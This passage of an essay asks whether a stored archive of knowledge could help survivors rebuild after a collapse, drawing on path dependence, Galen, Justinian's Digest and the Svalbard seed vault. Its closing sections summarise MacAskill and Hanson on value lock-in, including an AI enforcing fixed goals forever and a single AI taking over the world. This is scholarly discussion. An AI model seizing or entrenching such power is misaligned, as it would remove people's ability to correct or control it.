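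Students can improve a paper plane by themselves in a few minutes, so the result may not apply to smelting. It is still a reason not to fill a store with six competing ways to make soap. Readers would probably do better with one method that works and a short note on how to tell when it has gone wrong.

### What should go on the shelves?

Conant and Metcalf's plan for Harvard would have put half a million volumes on microfilm and left survivors to find the useful pages themselves. Kevin Kelly's essay *The Library of Utility*, on The Technium, proposes storing about 10,000 paper books in a library on a remote mountain. Keepers might seal it for most of the year and open it for a few months to add books and let people do research.

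Kelly would arrange the books in sequences, so readers could start from what they already knew. Someone who could make waterproof glue would go straight to the instructions for plywood, while others would start with the glue. He thinks existing libraries are bad at this. In a university library, it would be very hard to find out how to turn ore into sheet metal, because the information is either missing or scattered across many books and journals. He also admits that much practical knowledge has never been written down, and that people now often record it as video.

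In *The Knowledge* (2014), Dartnell is more selective still and looks for ideas that would let readers work out much else for themselves. Two examples are the scientific method and germ theory, which explains why people should boil water, wash their hands and keep latrines away from wells. He also includes inventions that people could have made much earlier if they had thought of them, such as the wheelbarrow, which reached medieval Europe more than a thousand years after the Romans had the wheels, wood and carpentry to build one.

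These are the kinds of knowledge that text passes on best. A reader who learns that a wheelbarrow has one wheel at the front can build one with ordinary carpentry skills. A steam turbine needs good steel, precise machining and lubricants, each of which needs its own chain of skills and suppliers. So Dartnell's starting knowledge could do a lot for health and farming within a few years, but most of the tacit knowledge is needed for the steps from his list to an industrial economy.

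In the Long Now Foundation post on the Manual for Civilization, Alexander Rose doubts that instructions are the main thing survivors lack, and the history of Rome's water supply supports him. The city had eleven aqueducts when about a million people lived there. The population later fell to a few tens of thousands. A treatise on the aqueducts by Frontinus, who had run the system, survived at Monte Cassino throughout this period, but the remaining residents had little use for most of the aqueducts and no government that could maintain them.

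The same post says a book might still have helped, given how long the world took to regain Roman levels of technology and organisation. Both views can be right about different techniques. People can learn from a ruined aqueduct that water can be carried across a valley, and much of how to do it, but they can't learn germ theory from a ruined hospital. Survivors are most likely to lack knowledge that leaves no visible trace, so that knowledge deserves the space in a small store.

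### Could distant readers read it?

Printed books have an advantage over digital files because people can read them without a machine. *Escaping the Digital Dark Age* (Brand, 1999) noted that magnetic tapes and CD-ROMs last about ten years, and that archivists had to copy digital records to new formats about every 18 months. Acid-free paper lasts about 500 years in a library with decent air-conditioning. Few survivors would have air-conditioning, but a dry cave or desert building might be good enough.

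Five hundred years is shorter than many estimates of how long recovery would take. For longer periods, the survivors' descendants would have to recopy the books, as Byzantine and Irish scribes did, or the builders would have to use stone, ceramic or metal. The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk holds texts in more than a thousand languages, etched microscopically in metal. Its readers would need a microscope, so they would have to recover some of the lost technology before they could use the disk.

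A durable text is useless if nobody can read it. Scientific American's *Doomsday* points out that a first generation struggling to eat might not teach its children to read. Their descendants would then have to reinvent writing and decipher the old books. Even if they succeeded, they might not know which questions to ask, and instructions for making a transistor would be no use to people who make arrowheads from stone.

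Scholars have deciphered some dead scripts, but it took a long time. The last dated hieroglyphic inscription is from AD 394, and nobody could read hieroglyphs properly again until Jean-François Champollion deciphered them in the 1820s. He had the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in hieroglyphs and Greek, and he knew Coptic, a later form of the Egyptian language. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, for which no such translation exists.

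A store could help by repeating its key pages in several major languages and including a picture primer that teaches the alphabet. It would be better still if survivors never stopped reading. A community of 200 adults, a tenth of whom can read, has 20 possible teachers. A school needs only one of them and a few books that people want to use, which is another reason to include advice on childbirth and crops, which people can use from the first year.

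### The Svalbard withdrawals

People have already had to use one large store after a disaster, though it holds seeds, not books. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault opened in 2008 inside a mountain on a Norwegian island in the Arctic. Seed banks send it duplicates of their collections in sealed boxes, and only the bank that deposited a box can take it back.

One depositor was ICARDA, an international research centre for farming in dry regions, whose main seed bank was at Tel Hadya, near Aleppo in Syria. By the time the civil war made the site unworkable, ICARDA had sent about 116,000 samples to Svalbard, including wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas. In 2015 it made the vault's first withdrawal, of about 38,000 samples, and it withdrew more in 2017 and 2019. Its staff planted the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, built new working collections, and began sending fresh duplicates back to Svalbard in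 2017.

The vault worked as its founders intended, but under much easier conditions than a global collapse. ICARDA still had a budget, trained staff, and land in two countries at peace. Aircraft could carry the boxes from the Arctic, and the staff had catalogues identifying each sample. They also knew how to grow thousands of varieties without mixing them up.

Survivors who opened a seed vault would have to multiply the seed before they could plant a field. A typical sample has about 500 seeds. For wheat that is roughly 20 grams, enough to sow two square metres. If each harvest returned twenty times the seed sown and nobody ate any, growing enough seed for one hectare from one sample would take three seasons. Hungry survivors would do better with ordinary grain from a nearby barn. The vault would be useful later, when they needed a variety that could resist a new disease or tolerate a drier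 climate, but they would also need plant breeders by then.

Seeds are also easier to store than skills. A living seed will grow into the right plant even if the farmer doesn't understand genetics, and the plant can produce more seeds, whereas a manual is useful only if someone understands it, and people have to make any new copies.

### What decides whether a store works

Having many copies is the easiest condition to meet, because printing 50 sets of a few thousand books costs less than many office buildings do. Literacy matters most, since people who can no longer read can't use a store, but the store's builders can influence it only a little. Readers can use only the methods they have the tools and materials for, so a store should start from scrap, wood and clay and explain how to make each tool from simpler ones. It should also explain why each method works, so that people who lack one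 material can find another, as Smeaton did with limestone.

Teachers are harder to provide. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory work, concludes that people are more likely to build on earlier achievements when they can teach or talk to each other, and when groups are large or partly connected. A store is therefore most promising in the first few decades after a collapse, when a former nurse or mechanic could still teach a class from the manual and correct mistakes. The store's builders might do more good by placing books in existing schools and workshops than by sealing them in a vault for strangers to find 300 years later.

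The "recovery drills" that the Future Fund wanted could test much of this. The closest so far is the Toaster Project, which the Long Now Foundation lists among its resources. In 2009 Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. Modern books on metallurgy were no help to someone working alone, so he used a sixteenth-century treatise to learn how to smelt iron ore. His first batch of iron was unusable, and he finished the smelting with a microwave oven. The toaster took nine months to make and ran for about five seconds.

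One determined amateur proves little, but an organiser could run the same sort of trial with many teams. Every team would get a scrapyard and have to make something useful, such as a pump or a small lathe. One group would get nothing else, a second would also get a manual, and a third would get the manual and a week with a skilled practitioner. If 20% of teams succeeded with the manual alone and 60% succeeded with a practitioner as well, about 23 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the manual helped.

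The next stage would be the most informative. Each successful team would hand its tools and notes to a new team that had never met the practitioner, and that team would hand over to another. If the fourth team could still make a working pump, the manual would have preserved the skill rather than just reminded someone of it. If the skill died out, the organisers could see at which step it had failed, ask an expert why, and rewrite the page. Success would not show that survivors could do the same, because no drill could reproduce hunger or three centuries without schools. But if well-fed volunteers failed with the manual, survivors would be very unlikely to succeed with it.

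## Would a knowledge store fix the path of those who use it?

Survivors who learned to build a pump from a manual would also copy choices its writers made without much thought, such as the units of measurement and the pitch of the screws. They might copy the writers' mistakes and moral opinions too. If survivors would probably have rebuilt without the store, even slight lasting damage from this copying could outweigh the store's benefits.

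### The typewriter keyboard

Economists often cite the QWERTY keyboard as an example of an early choice that stuck. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that struck the paper kept jamming, so Sholes spent years rearranging the letters, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon stopped the jamming, and some had a more sensible layout, whose home row held ten letters that can make over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

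David attributes this to touch typing, which teachers taught on Remington's layout from the late 1880s. A typewriter was useful only to an office that could hire someone who knew its layout. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine gave beginners another reason to learn QWERTY. Typists could not easily change their habits, even though manufacturers could change the keys cheaply. David calls these conditions, in order, technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and the quasi-irreversibility of investment.

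W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a model in 1989, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* sets out the model with its numbers. Some people prefer technique A and others prefer technique B. The first user gets a benefit of 10 from their preferred technique and 8 from the other, and each technique becomes worth 1 more for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once A leads by more than 20 users, even people who prefer B do better by choosing A. Which technique wins depends on who happens to arrive first.

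In a second version, everyone gets the same return from a given technique. A's return starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. After 90 adoptions, A would return 19 and B 31. But each newcomer compares only their current returns, so nobody ever starts with B.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak layout of the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days, but the paper showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments. According to Puffert, it cites studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

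Sholes's layout was also deliberate. On early Remingtons, the type bars were most likely to jam when neighbouring ones were struck in quick succession. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often this would happen when typing out *A Tale of Two Cities* and found it would be about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak and once every 14 with an alphabetical keyboard. This explains why Sholes chose the layout, but people kept it long after typewriters had stopped jamming.

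Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices often persist. They distinguish between harmless persistence, mistakes that people could recognise only later, and mistakes that people could have avoided at a reasonable cost with what they already knew. They think avoidable mistakes rarely last, because anyone who sees a better outcome can profit by bringing it about. In Arthur's second version, for example, a company that owned technique B could sell it at a loss to the first users and raise the price later.

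Two railway examples from Puffert are better guides to what might happen after a collapse. Over half of the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, because George Stephenson had worked with it on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually preferred a broader gauge, and Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Stephenson's gauge has outlasted all of the original equipment because new track and wheels have to fit those already in use.

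The other example is the small coal wagon, which British railways kept using until the mid-twentieth century. One historian estimates that larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the small ones, and regulations required the railways either to carry them or to compensate the owners. The wagons disappeared only after the state nationalised the railways and the mines. The law protected people who gained from a bad arrangement, which is also how many unjust institutions have lasted.

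### Screw threads after a collapse

Survivors in scattered towns would at first avoid most of these pressures. If two towns never trade, neither gains anything by using the other's screw threads. The pressure to conform would begin when the towns met, but by then a store's manuals might already have determined which thread they would share. Suppose 25 workshops have learned one thread from the same manual. In Arthur's first version, a new workshop that would have preferred a different thread gets 10.5 by adopting theirs and 10 by using the other, so it adopts theirs.

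Fixing the path of a knowledge store's users would usually help them. North America had six widely used railway gauges by the 1870s, and Australia still has three. A manual that recommended one gauge would spare survivors the work of merging several, and it would hardly matter if another gauge were a few per cent better.

A manual could also give survivors some of the foresight on which Liebowitz and Margolis rely. Its writers could recommend technique B in Arthur's second version and explain that its benefits come later. The first 30 users would do worse than with A, but the community as a whole would be better off after 61 users. Hungry people might reasonably refuse to wait that long, and nobody would be rich enough to sell them B at a loss.

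However, readers would also inherit choices that were accidents of history. Puffert recounts the economist Robin Cowan's argument that the light-water reactor became the standard civilian design because governments in a hurry adapted it from submarines during the Cold War. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice, although other designs might have become better with the same effort. A store would hold decades of knowledge about light-water reactors and little about the alternatives, so its readers might sensibly make the same choice.

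Moral and political ideas don't obviously need a shared standard in the way screw threads do, since two people can trade while disagreeing about who should rule. When a book shapes such ideas for centuries, it is usually because teachers, examiners and judges require others to follow it. Two recovered texts show how long such requirements can last.

### Galen's anatomy

Galen, the Greek doctor whose works Hunayn collected, based his anatomy largely on animals, because Roman law forbade him to dissect human bodies. He made several discoveries, including that the larynx produces the voice. He also wrongly described a network of vessels at the base of the human brain, which exists in sheep but not in people, and invisible pores through the wall between the two sides of the heart.

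Italian universities built their medical teaching around Latin translations of Galen's works. Mondino de Luzzi dissected an executed woman before students in Bologna in 1315. Later in the century, several universities made students attend dissections before they could become doctors of medicine. But a professor usually read aloud from Galen while a barber-surgeon did the cutting. *The role of Vesalius and his contemporaries* (Xiang and Venkatesan, 2022) says that if the corpse did not match the book, the teachers declared the corpse abnormal. *Post-Mortem Pedagogy*, a history of dissection, adds that they sometimes blamed the dead person's sins.

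Jacopo Berengario da Carpi doubted in print in the 1520s that the network of vessels existed. In 1539 Andreas Vesalius, who taught at Padua, still compared his fear of disputing Galen to a fear of doubting the immortality of the soul. Four years later he published *De humani corporis fabrica*, with large illustrations drawn from human dissections. Nutton (2024), in *Galenic Anatomy in the Long Renaissance*, explains that several anatomists had already noticed discrepancies, but Vesalius stressed that Galen's errors were systematic and came from relying on animals. According to *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation*, Jacques Dubois, who had taught Vesalius in Paris, replied that Galen had been right and that the human body must have changed since.

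In Europe, 228 years passed between Mondino's dissection and Vesalius's book. Dissected bodies showed evidence against Galen throughout that time, but most of the people with the authority to change the teaching did not do the cutting. Findings also spread poorly. Most European anatomists of Vesalius's time did not know that the physician Ibn al-Nafis had contradicted Galen in about 1242 by describing how blood passes through the lungs.

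A fuller text of Galen's works helped anatomists to overturn his authority. Explore Galen's *Anatomical Illustrations* points out that Galen had told his readers to dissect for themselves, and that Vesalius was following this instruction. Medieval readers often had incomplete versions of Galen's works. According to the Becker Medical Library, the first complete Greek edition came out in 1525, and a Latin translation of his guide to dissection, which Berengario helped to edit, followed in 1529. Nutton describes a surge of interest in dissection soon afterwards, and Vesalius's book came out only 14 years after the translation. Printing and easier access to corpses also helped.

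Galen's treatments lasted longer than his anatomy. European doctors commonly bled patients, as he had recommended, until the late nineteenth century, some 300 years after Vesalius corrected his anatomical errors. An anatomist can look for a pore in the heart, but a doctor has to compare many patients to learn whether bleeding works, because any one patient might have recovered anyway. The writers of a store should therefore worry most about errors that readers cannot easily check.

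### Justinian's Digest

In 533 the emperor Justinian published the Digest in Constantinople, a collection of excerpts from earlier Roman jurists on property, contracts, inheritance, crime and many other subjects. Historians have found almost no trace of anyone in western Europe using it between about 600 and the 1070s. Around 1100 Irnerius and other teachers in Bologna began to lecture on it, and students from all over Europe took it home. In 1495 the Holy Roman Empire founded a supreme court and required half of its judges to have studied law, which mostly meant Roman law. Governments later replaced Roman law with their own codes, beginning with Prussia in 1794 and France in 1804, but judges in parts of Germany could still apply it directly until 1900.

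The Digest therefore influenced European courts for about 800 years, longer than Galen's anatomy dominated the universities. It gave merchants and judges from different countries a common vocabulary for sales, loans and partnerships that was far more detailed than that of most local customs. Much of this vocabulary survives in the codes that replaced the Digest, because their drafters had studied Roman law. English common-law courts never adopted the Digest in the same way, and England was the first country to industrialise, so a country evidently didn't need it to industrialise.

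Some of the law passed on by Justinian's compilation was cruel. Jurists took rules for torturing suspects from it when continental courts began to use torture in the thirteenth century. The courts might have turned to torture anyway, since the Church had withdrawn its support for trial by ordeal in 1215 and judges needed another way to get proof. A Castilian code of the same century drew on Justinian's law of slavery, and Spanish officials later applied that code in the Americas.

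But readers could use the Digest for opposite purposes. One jurist in it calls slavery contrary to nature, while hundreds of other passages deal with owning slaves. Another passage gives the ruler's will the force of law because the people have handed over their power to him. Royal lawyers liked the first half of that sentence, and defenders of popular government liked the second. Justinian had forbidden commentaries on the Digest, but in the thirteenth century Accursius wrote about 97,000 notes on Justinian's law books, and many courts treated the notes as almost equal to the text.

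Nobody could test a law by experiment, so people corrected the Digest by reinterpreting it, and eventually by passing new laws, which required governments strong enough to impose them. A store's advice on politics could likewise survive for centuries among people who had a strong legal profession but no parliament.

### Could an archive repeat the catastrophe?

One entry in the Future Fund's collection of ideas from the public, *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals*, proposed starting with paper copies of parts of Wikipedia and the ten most important books, sent to 100 places likely to survive a catastrophe, such as bunkers and sites in New Zealand. A reader supported the idea but wanted to control the contents. The same comment appears under a related proposal, *Resilient ways to archive valuable technical / cultural / ecological information*.

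The reader thought that people are more likely than nature to cause a collapse, and that technology gives them the means. An archive holding a fair sample of today's knowledge, or even just the knowledge we think most important, might therefore lead the next civilisation into the same catastrophe. A very durable archive might do this to every later civilisation. The reader suggested describing thorium reactors but not uranium ones, including only clean energy sources and farming that causes little suffering, and leaving out literature that glorifies war or natural death.

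The argument is right that a collapse would be evidence against some of the knowledge that preceded it. But survivors without an archive might invent the same technologies, so the danger with an archive has to be compared with the danger without one. Suppose a civilisation with full instructions and warnings about a dangerous technology is certain to develop it and then has a 20% chance of destroying itself, while one that rediscovers the technology without warnings has a 30% chance. Leaving the technology out of the archive is then safer only if the chance of rediscovery is below two thirds.

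David Manheim would probably expect survivors to rediscover technologies that a knowledge store left out. In the discussion MichaelA started about Jebari's talk, Manheim suggested, with low confidence, that people have to develop technologies in a fairly fixed order because, for example, good metals need large-scale industry. On that view, leaving out a chapter would delay a technology but rarely prevent it. Survivors could also learn from ruins. Nobody could hide from them that their ancestors had dug coal out of enormous pits, and a ruler who found an abandoned missile silo could tell that a powerful weapon had existed, but not what had happened to the people who used it.

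The thorium proposal also has a technical problem, because a useful chapter on thorium would have to include much of what the reader wanted to leave out. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, so engineers need uranium or plutonium to start the reactor. The reactor then turns thorium into uranium-233, which can fuel a bomb.

Selection also imposes the selectors' values. A ban on poetry that glorifies war would probably exclude the *Iliad*, and a starving farmer might not share the selectors' views about livestock. Justinian claimed that the commissioners who compiled the Digest had cut three million lines of legal writing to 150,000, and he allowed them to alter what they kept. Most of what they left out is now lost, so later readers could rarely check what the original jurists had written. However, a store with limited space has to leave out most books, and including everything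 would not be neutral, because people have written far more about some subjects than others.

It seems reasonable to omit detailed instructions for things with few peaceful uses, such as making a pathogen more contagious. The case for omitting broad fields such as chemistry or nuclear physics is much weaker, because survivors would also lose the knowledge they need to make fertiliser and medicines and to understand the dangers.

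### A test for whoever finds it

Another reader of *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals* worried that one group might find the manual and reach the industrial age within decades while everybody else still used stone tools, and that this group's values would then shape the whole world. The reader proposed dividing the manual into stages and making its finders pass a test of values to unlock each one, so that, if the tests worked, only people with good values would come to rule the Earth.

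A written test can check only what people write. A tyrant could order a well-read prisoner to supply the right answers, or break open the next box. If the test worked, it would give one group power over everybody else because of opinions its members held at the time. It might also keep medical advice from people who failed.

Making more copies is a simpler protection against a monopoly. Suppose each copy independently has a 5% chance of reaching a group that can use it. With ten copies, if at least one reaches such a group, there is a 79% chance that only one does. With 100 copies, that chance falls to 3%. The groups might still fight, but none would start as the only one with the knowledge.

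Arranging the books by difficulty, as Kevin Kelly proposed, would slow readers down without anyone having to judge their morals. People who had not yet learned to make good steel could do little with a chapter on turbines. The delay would give them time to set up schools and courts before they had powerful machines, though a warlord's engineers could work through the same sequence. The store's builders could also put medicine, farming and ways to check a claim first.

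A knowledge store could usefully include several competing views on government, morality and religion. Medieval lawyers learned to argue partly by reconciling jurists who contradicted one another in the Digest, and a student with only one approved author on each subject would get less of this practice. The earlier advice to give one method for making soap still holds, because readers will soon notice if their soap is bad, whereas they may not discover that a constitution is bad for generations.

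Recording past failures, as Ezell and colleagues want their lunar archive to do, may be the best of these options. Liebowitz and Margolis excuse people who make a mistake that they could recognise only afterwards. A store could give survivors that hindsight by explaining how separate railway gauges became expensive, how teachers defended Galen even when the corpse in front of them contradicted him, and how elected leaders have made themselves dictators. The last account would also instruct an aspiring dictator, but rulers have rarely needed a book to learn how to seize power, and their subjects might benefit more from learning to recognise the early signs.

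### Guesses about later values

How much a store should try to preserve today's values depends on what survivors would believe without it. In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) asked readers of the EA Forum to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers completely, and to estimate in how many of them people's values would be worse, similar or better in the long run than if there had been no collapse. Readers could decide for themselves which values were good.

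| Who answered | Worse | Similar | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Jack_S | 45 | no such category | 55 |
| Charles Guthmann | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Sharmake | 69 | 30 | 1 |

These are four people's personal guesses, and Guthmann admitted to having almost no idea. Manheim gave no numbers but expected most modern values to survive if fewer than 99% of people died, although some norms might collapse for good. Another reader thought the survivors' ability to coordinate would matter more than their values.

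Jack_S reported two arguments from a reading group. The pessimistic one is that we have been lucky. Most past societies had much worse values, and the world has so far avoided a centuries-long global dictatorship, so our values may be among the best 10% that history could have produced. If a collapse made people start over, they would probably do worse. The optimistic argument assumes that our values are about average for people who started where humans were in 1000 BC. Survivors would remember some of the moral progress made since then, so they would start from a better position and should end up with better values.

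Manheim doubted that we had been lucky, arguing that moral reasoning developed once and could do so again, and that a world dominated by other empires might have taken economic equality seriously sooner. Jack_S replied that much could have gone differently, for example if the Nazi or Soviet empire had been dominant while most countries were modernising, but was unsure and wanted to hear from historians.

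The two arguments make different assumptions about how much survivors would remember, and a store could change how much they do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that survivors forget almost everything. If they do, they have a 10% chance of ending up with better values than ours; if they remember a good deal, they have a 70% chance. The overall chance is 46%, and a store that halved the risk of forgetting would raise it to 58%. Both arguments therefore support preserving moral and political writing, unless one believes that today's values are worse than those people would probably reach by starting again.

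### How long could the influence last?

A store would matter much less in the long run if its influence wore off. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argues that people in the past could not control the distant future because they died, could not choose exactly what their successors would value, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. New technology might remove all three limits. Rulers might stop ageing, or exist as software that could be copied. People might design the preferences of the next generation. An advanced AI might enforce a constitution forever, with its keepers comparing later versions against a stored original.

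MacAskill adds that a temporary hold on power could become permanent. A world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then the next 40. An older text could also gain lasting influence. If the United States led the world in AI and built its constitutional principles into lasting institutions, its eighteenth-century founders would have shaped the far future without knowing that AI was possible.

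The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world. In the other, competition in a stable world gradually leaves only the values that spread best. Hanson doubts the first, because living for ever does not keep values fixed. Cities, companies and nations can outlive their members, yet their aims change, and software decays as the systems around it change. An immortal power would also have to conquer everyone else, and he thinks a sudden takeover by a single AI is unlikely.

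Hanson worries more about MacAskill's remedy of limiting competition between societies while people work out what is right. Any central body strong enough to do that could impose its own values, and Hanson guesses that this would make the world's values converge much faster than competition would. If so, the staged manual that puts one approved group in charge is particularly dangerous, and many independent stores with varied contents are safer.

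Hanson's examples show that long life alone does not keep goals fixed, but they do not fully answer MacAskill. New people are always joining a company or a nation, while an AI could check itself against an exact copy of its original goals. A book also preserves its original wording, but people have to interpret and enforce it, whereas MacAskill's machines would do both themselves. The Digest returned after more than four centuries of neglect, but it governed nobody until judges chose to apply it, and they read it in their own way.

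Survivors would have no such machines for a long time. If a fifth of a store's influence on values faded every century, about half would remain after 300 years, 11% after 1,000 and 1% after 2,000. A store that helped people recover quickly would therefore have more influence left when they regained the technology to make values permanent. Its influence could also fade much more slowly, as the Digest's did, or people could rediscover the store just before that technology returned.

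Advice about clean water would have saved most of the lives it would ever save long before anyone had the means to rule forever. Advice about limiting rulers, however, would matter most if people still took it seriously when someone first gained those means.
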